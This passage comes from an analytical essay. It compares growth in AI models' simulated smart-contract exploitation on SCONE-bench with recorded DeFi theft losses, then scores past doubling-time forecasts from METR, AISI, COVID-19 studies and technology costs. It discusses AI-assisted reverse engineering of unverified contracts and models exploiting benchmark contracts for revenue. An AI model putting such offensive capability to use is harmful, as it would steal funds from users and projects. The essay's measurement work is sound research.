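If losses doubled every 1.3 months, the total for each half-year would be about 24 times the total for the whole year before it. Losses from code and protocol attacks would then have been about $15 billion in the first half of 2026, about 70 times the maximum consistent with TRM's figures.

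This doesn't rule out thefts by AI doubling every 1.3 months, because they may have started as a tiny share of the total. By the same arithmetic, they could have grown that fast without exceeding $210 million in early 2026 if they totaled less than about $9 million in all of 2025, or 1.4% of that year's code and protocol losses. But such growth would soon be noticeable in total losses, since these thefts would increase tenfold every 4.3 months.

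### More thefts, but smaller ones

The number of thefts did rise. TRM Labs counted 125 smart-contract exploits in the first half of 2026, compared with 77 code and protocol attacks in all of 2025. If growth was steady and exponential, that would mean a doubling time of about five months, or 3.6 months counting only the 52 code exploits in 2025. Both are close to the doubling times from time-horizon studies.

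The match may be a coincidence. The median loss across all types of hack fell from $1.3 million in 2025 to $219,000 in early 2026. Thieves may have turned to smaller targets, as one would expect if AI made attacks cheaper, or TRM may have become better at recording small thefts. The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Blockaid found 3.4 times as many "high-threshold" exploits in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, which suggests that better recording of tiny thefts isn't the whole explanation. But SlowMist's count of DeFi incidents fell from 339 in 2024 to 126 in 2025, so a trend measured from 2024 would look very different.

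Counts also vary between trackers. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) lists 135 incidents for the first half of 2026, while TRM counts 207 and Blockaid 212. Their dollar totals are much closer, at $940 million, $972 million and $1.1 billion, because all three include the thefts from KelpDAO and Drift, which together came to $577 million.

### Did the thieves use AI?

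Four days after the models in the October scan discovered the unclaimed fees, a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues describe this as an independent discovery. A blockchain records what an attacker did, but not whether the attacker found the flaw with an AI model or by reading the code unaided.

Chainalysis, another company that traces crypto transactions, examined four attacks on contracts with unpublished source code: Truebit, Trusted Volumes, Aperture Finance and Ekubo. The losses totaled $36.7 million, including $26.2 million from Truebit. The attackers had to work out what each contract did from its compiled code. Chainalysis says this once took a skilled person days per contract and "can now be partially automated", according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*.

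This shows only that AI could have helped. People could reverse engineer contracts before language models existed. Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts* reports that Chainalysis thinks the Truebit attacker had probably practiced on smaller targets first, which could explain the success without AI. According to MEXC, thieves have taken more than $1 billion from contracts with published code, so these four attacks make up a small part of the total.

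The SCONE-bench results are slight evidence that AI did not carry out the Truebit theft alone. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best released model at the time, failed on that contract, and the two models that succeeded came out three months after the theft. The thief could still have used another company's model, or used a model for only part of the work.

The evidence that attackers used AI in the two largest thefts of early 2026 is also indirect. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports TRM's view that the attackers appear to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. TRM considers AI use highly likely because the thefts showed such a leap in sophistication. But TRM attributes both thefts to North Korea, and also blames North Korean hackers for the 2025 Bybit theft, so these attackers were already very capable.

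Even if AI use were proven in these two cases, we would learn little about the skill SCONE-bench measures. According to Gattermayer and colleagues, the KelpDAO attacker forged a message after compromising systems outside the blockchain, and the Drift attacker gained control of the accounts that governed the application. Usage records from an AI company or files from an attacker's computer would be much better evidence of AI use than the sophistication of a theft.

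### Why losses might not follow capability

The gap between losses and simulated revenue could mean that 1.3 months is the wrong doubling time for skill. There are good independent reasons to think so, since one or two contracts account for most of the revenue and larger test sets show slower growth. The losses add little to that case, because even a doubling time of five months would imply about $1 billion in losses from code and protocol attacks in the first half of 2026, roughly five times the most that TRM's figures allow. Nearly every test shows models improving at least that fast, so something other than an error in the fitted doubling time must be keeping losses from rising with capability.

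When a model learns to reproduce an old theft, simulated revenue rises but the real loss stays the same. If the model had attacked first, it would mostly have taken money that a person would otherwise have stolen. Total losses rise only if AI finds flaws that human thieves would miss, exploits flaws before the owners fix them, or makes it worthwhile to steal smaller sums.

Most flawed contracts also hold little money. Beyer cites Perez and Livshits's study of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them, and a small number of the flagged contracts held most of the money at risk. A shortage of money in DeFi as a whole is a less likely explanation. The sector's size is $130 billion according to Bloomberg's headline, and 2025's losses from code and protocol attacks were about 0.5% of that.

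Defenders have access to AI too. Developers fixed all 36 exploitable flaws reported in *SmartMemory*. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) reports that AI agents at the Ethereum Foundation found real bugs in software the network depends on, including one that let an attacker crash a program remotely. Fast responses can also reduce losses after an attack. According to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*, the DeFi application Venus froze $3 million under an attacker's control, which left the attacker with a net loss.

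Audits protect only what the auditors examine. Gattermayer and colleagues found earlier public audits for 68 of the projects attacked in early 2026. In 46 of those cases, the attackers exploited something outside the audits' scope.

Limits on access can explain only the most recent part of the gap. Thieves in early 2026 couldn't simply buy access to Mythos Preview, so the amount it stole in simulation is weak evidence of what they could do. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to become widely available within six to twelve months. But the 1.3-month estimate also includes GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which were on sale to the public in 2025.

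Repeating the October scan every few months could help separate these explanations. Testers would run both GPT-5 and the newest model on each batch of new contracts. If GPT-5 found fewer flaws with each batch, the contracts would probably be getting safer. If the newest model found far more flaws than GPT-5 in the same contracts while recorded losses stayed flat, capability would be growing without a matching rise in theft.

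## How growth rates fitted to short series have fared as forecasts

A doubling time summarizes past data, but most people who quote one want to know what will happen next. Enough time has passed to check some earlier growth rates for AI against later results. Researchers have also scored forecasts of epidemics and technology costs, often much more systematically than forecasts of AI.

### METR's seven-month doubling time

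In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues based their main forecast on a doubling time of 212 days, which came from 13 models over six years. They had less confidence in the 70-day estimate from SWE-bench Verified and in the 104-day estimate for recent models, because the latter relied on only six models.

Later models provide a test. The table extends each rate from the 59-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

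| Model | At 212 days | At 104 days | At 70 days | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 6.1 hours | 14.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 9.9 hours | 30 hours | About 12 hours |

Within a year, the horizon forecast from the 212-day doubling time was two doublings too low, and the forecast from the 70-day doubling time was 1.3 doublings too high. The 104-day doubling time missed by less than a third of a doubling both times. The measurements are imprecise, but METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, excludes the forecasts from the other two doubling times.

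This doesn't mean that forecasters should always prefer the most recent data. Kwa and colleagues had noticed from six models that growth might have sped up, and suggested this might be because developers had begun training models to carry out long series of actions. But six models were too few to show whether this training would keep growth high or give a one-time gain.

When METR repeated the analysis in January 2026, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, within the original interval of 171 to 249. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. The long-run figure was stable but a poor guide to the next year, because an average over nearly seven years changes little when growth speeds up in the last two.

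The original interval accounted for chance variation in the choice of tasks and in individual runs. It left out changes in the growth rate, which Kwa and colleagues named as one of their two main sources of uncertainty about the future. In one of their examples, making the doubling time twice as long delays the arrival of a one-month time horizon by 4.8 years, while halving the current horizon delays it by only 0.6 years.

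Their 80% interval for reaching that milestone, 167 working hours, runs from late 2028 to early 2031, which is still in the future. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. At the doubling time they give, 3.6 months, models would reach 167 hours around September 2027, more than a year before the interval begins.

### When the test changes before the forecast comes due

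On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. Three weeks later Opus 4.6 came out, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Cotra then judged the forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

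In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to the 24 originally forecast in January, but it used new, harder tasks. On the old tasks, a doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have given about 74 hours by then. The January forecast therefore looks good on the new tasks and probably too low on the old ones, though the old tasks had become too easy to confirm this.

Forecasts about benchmarks can also fail to carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of more than five doublings in both cases.

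Some of that gap may depend on whose working time defines a task's length. When Kwa and colleagues tested real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the companies used their own staff's times, their horizons would be much shorter than METR's for the same models. The doubling time would be the same if the ratio between the horizons stayed constant. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is little evidence, but if the gap is growing, the benchmark trend overstates the growth rate for internal work.

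### The UK institute's estimates

AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI capability on hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Both times, the models that came next improved faster than estimated.

A rough calculation shows that both growth rates were far too low to predict Mythos Preview's performance. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. By April 7, 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, the horizon would have grown to about 28 minutes at the slower rate and 40 minutes at the faster one. With the same token limit, Mythos Preview succeeded even on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

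The February estimate had seemed stable when AISI left out one model at a time, but that check can't detect a change that comes with the next model. AISI also calculated that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the 80% doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. One new model has little effect on a fit to many models, so estimates from a long series are steadier but slower to reflect a real change.

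### Growth that slowed down

These AI forecasts were mostly too low, but a well-known estimate of growth in the computing power used to train AI models turned out too high. Kwa and colleagues cite Amodei and Hernandez, who found that this computing power doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and later research that puts the doubling time at 6 to 10 months. Over six years, the first rate gives 21 doublings and the later ones give 7 to 12. Extending the original trend for that long would have overestimated computing power by at least nine doublings, or a factor of about 500.

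Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests growth curves more systematically. For each of four measures of AI capability, including METR's time horizon, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the series, scored their predictions for later AI models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit.

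On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, write out long chains of steps before giving an answer. Their scores started higher and rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. On the fourth measure, based on the WeirdML problems, a single straight line did best.

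The two-line fit benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted the second line before the first reasoning models came out. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on each of the three measures. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the data couldn't determine a precise growth rate, even though most of the series go back to 2022 or 2023.

### Early doubling times for COVID-19

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem in January 2020, when they had a few weeks of reported cases from Wuhan. Three early published studies put the doubling time between 6.4 and 7.4 days, according to *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence*, while two preprints gave 2.9 to 4.6 days. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) later combined individual case reports from across China with domestic travel data and estimated, in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute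 Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, that infections in Wuhan had doubled every 2.3 to 3.3 days.

The difference matters for planning because infections grow 16-fold in four weeks if they double every 7 days, and about 1,000-fold if they double every 2.8 days.

*Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* estimated that health authorities had detected about 5% of infections in Wuhan between January 1 and 22. A low detection rate doesn't distort the estimated growth rate if it stays constant, just as a constant error in task lengths doesn't, but a changing detection rate does.

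Suppose infections double every 2.8 days, or five times in two weeks. If testing can't keep up and the share of infections detected falls from 40% to 5% in that time, the share halves three times. Reported cases then double only twice, so they appear to double every 7 days. If the share instead rises from 5% to 20%, it doubles twice, so reported cases double seven times and appear to double every 2 days.

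The same problem appeared once China began nationwide reporting on January 20. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* gives doubling times from 1.4 days in Hunan to 3.1 days in Xinjiang over the next three weeks. Its estimate for Hubei, which includes Wuhan, is 2.5 days, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 2.6. The study notes that a lengthening doubling time means slower transmission only if the reporting rate hasn't changed. The narrow interval for Hubei doesn't account for such a change, just as the bootstrap intervals for SCONE-bench don't account for the choice of incidents.

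Incident selection can bias a growth estimate in the same way as case detection. An incident set contains some share of what a model could steal. If that share is larger for newer models, the estimated growth rate will be too high. This could happen if thieves had already emptied the easy contracts.

### Scored forecasts later in the pandemic

Rapid growth was hard to forecast even with better data. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* scored about 9.7 million state-level forecasts that 24 teams submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, predicting cases one to four weeks ahead. During the growth phases of three large waves, the forecasts' 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases less than half the time. Forecasts were generally worst when cases were rising or falling quickly.

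*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that forecasters at first predicted too few cases in the summer of 2021, then missed the July 17 peak and predicted far too many for the next three weeks. Their 90% intervals contained the outcome 62% to 69% of the time.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* compared forecasts from thirteen teams, using scoring rules that the organizers fixed in advance. The forecast intervals were again too narrow overall. Several models predicted deaths better than a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead, but for cases they did so only over shorter periods. Deaths are probably easier to predict because they follow infections by several weeks, so the infections behind next week's deaths have already happened. Forecasts that combined several models did well in both the American and the German-Polish study.

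### Fifty-three technologies

The best long-range record comes from technology costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. From each past date, they forecast later costs using only data from the preceding years, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

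They assumed that costs follow a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change and the shock is a random deviation from it. An ordinary log-linear fit treats deviations as temporary, so an unusually good year has no effect on the next. In a random walk each shock is permanent, so later progress starts from the new level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts, especially over short periods.

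The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The result can be wrong for two reasons:

- New shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a shock, τ independent shocks have a total variance of K²τ.
- The estimate of μ is itself uncertain. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m.

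Adding the two gives

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same m changes. The expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) when the error is measured in units of that estimate instead of the true K. This factor is 2 for m = 5 and 1.07 for m = 30. The table gives the error variance in units of K².

| Steps ahead (τ) | m = 5 | m = 5, K estimated | m = 30 | m = 30, K estimated |
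|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 200 | 33.3 | 35.8 |

If K, the standard deviation of the shock at each step, is known, a long history does little to improve a forecast of the next step, because most of the error comes from one new shock. Twenty steps ahead, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is 10K with five past changes and 5.8K with thirty. New shocks and uncertainty about the growth rate contribute equally to the variance when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the growth rate contributes more.

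Farmer and Lafond made most of their forecasts with m = 5. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Once they allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well, including their spread. Forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that progress was somewhat slower than predicted.

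Longer histories improved the forecasts throughout the tested range, up to m = 16. METR, by contrast, got better forecasts from a short recent series than from a long one. The growth rates of most technologies were steady enough for old data to remain useful, but the growth rate of AI time horizons changed.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with costs halving about every ten months on average. Its typical yearly shock was as large as a year's average progress, compared with about half as large for transistors. The rates from SCONE-bench are roughly 8 and 14 times the rate for DNA sequencing. If the pattern extends that far, forecasts based on them should have unusually wide ranges.

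A different method may not remove these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, and the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Likewise, agreement among AI forecasts built on the same recent models is weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

### The records side by side

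| Forecast | Observations | Time span | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 212 days | 13 models | Six years | 11 months | Too low by 2.0 doublings |
| Kwa and colleagues, 104 days | About six models | About a year | 11 months | Too low by 0.3 of a doubling |
| AISI, 8 months | A few models | To November 2025 | 5 months | Far too low |
| AISI, 4.7 months | A few more models | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 2 months | Far too low |
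| Cotra, 24 hours | METR's trend and judgment | 2019 to 2025 | 10 months | Close on new tasks, probably too low on old ones |
| Amodei and Hernandez, 3.4 months | Large training runs | Six years | Six years | Too high by 9 to 14 doublings |
| First published Wuhan estimates | Early reported cases | A few weeks | Four weeks | Too low by about 6 doublings |
| US Forecast Hub | State case counts | Varied by team | 1 to 4 weeks | 95% intervals right less than half the time in growth phases |
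| UK case forecasts | National case counts | Varied by team | 1 to 4 weeks | Too low, then far too high after the peak |
| Farmer and Lafond | Six yearly costs per technology | Five years | 1 to 20 years | Little bias up to 11 years, squared errors twice the simple formula |

The accuracy of these forecasts depended more on whether the growth rate stayed the same than on the number of observations. A forecast fitted to six models was better than one fitted to 13, and the pandemic forecasters had far more data than anyone studying AI. Nearly all the large misses came when the growth rate changed or when the measurements didn't reflect it.

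Individual technology forecasts were often far off, but Farmer and Lafond could say in advance how far off they were likely to be, because they had measured the errors of thousands of earlier forecasts. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated that solar panel costs were falling by about 10% a year, yet they still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They also cite several studies which found that intervals based on scatter around a fitted line are too narrow for forecasting. The published SCONE-bench intervals are based on that kind of scatter.

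The table is not a random sample of forecasts, because people are more likely to remember early estimates that proved spectacularly right or wrong than those that were merely unhelpful. Most of the forecasts in the METR, AISI and Cotra rows proved too low because of the same few AI models, so those rows count as roughly one case of unexpected acceleration. The COVID-19 hubs and the technology study avoid much of the selection problem by scoring every forecast in a defined collection. But Farmer and Lafond chose technologies for their study by checking whether each had improved enough over its full record, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which 13 to leave out.

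### Where the SCONE-bench estimates fall

By these standards, both SCONE-bench estimates are based on short histories. The December 2025 rate comes from ten models, so it covers at most nine steps between releases over a year. The faster rate from May 2026 covers four and a half months, or about four steps if there were five models.

The random-walk formula roughly estimates the likely errors if each release brings a typical shock of one doubling and releases continue at the same pace. A forecast one year ahead from the December data then has a variance of 9 + 81/9 = 18, or a typical error of 4.2 doublings, which is a factor of about 19 in either direction. From the May data, a year is 10.7 steps, so the variance is 10.7 + 10.7²/4 = 39 and the typical error is 6.3 doublings, a factor of about 76. If the squared errors were twice as large, as they were for technology costs, the typical errors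 would be about 6 and 9 doublings. The forecast rises are about 9 and 17 doublings.

Neither rate has had a fair test yet, because the two studies used different incidents and Mythos Preview has already exploited all 12 of the newer contracts.

A proper test would use thefts that haven't happened yet. Testers could choose two models released six months apart, publish a forecast of the ratio between their revenues, and run both on the next large batch of incidents under the same conditions. If the doubling time is 1.3 months, the newer model's revenue should be about 25 times the older one's. If it is 0.7 months, the ratio should be about 380.
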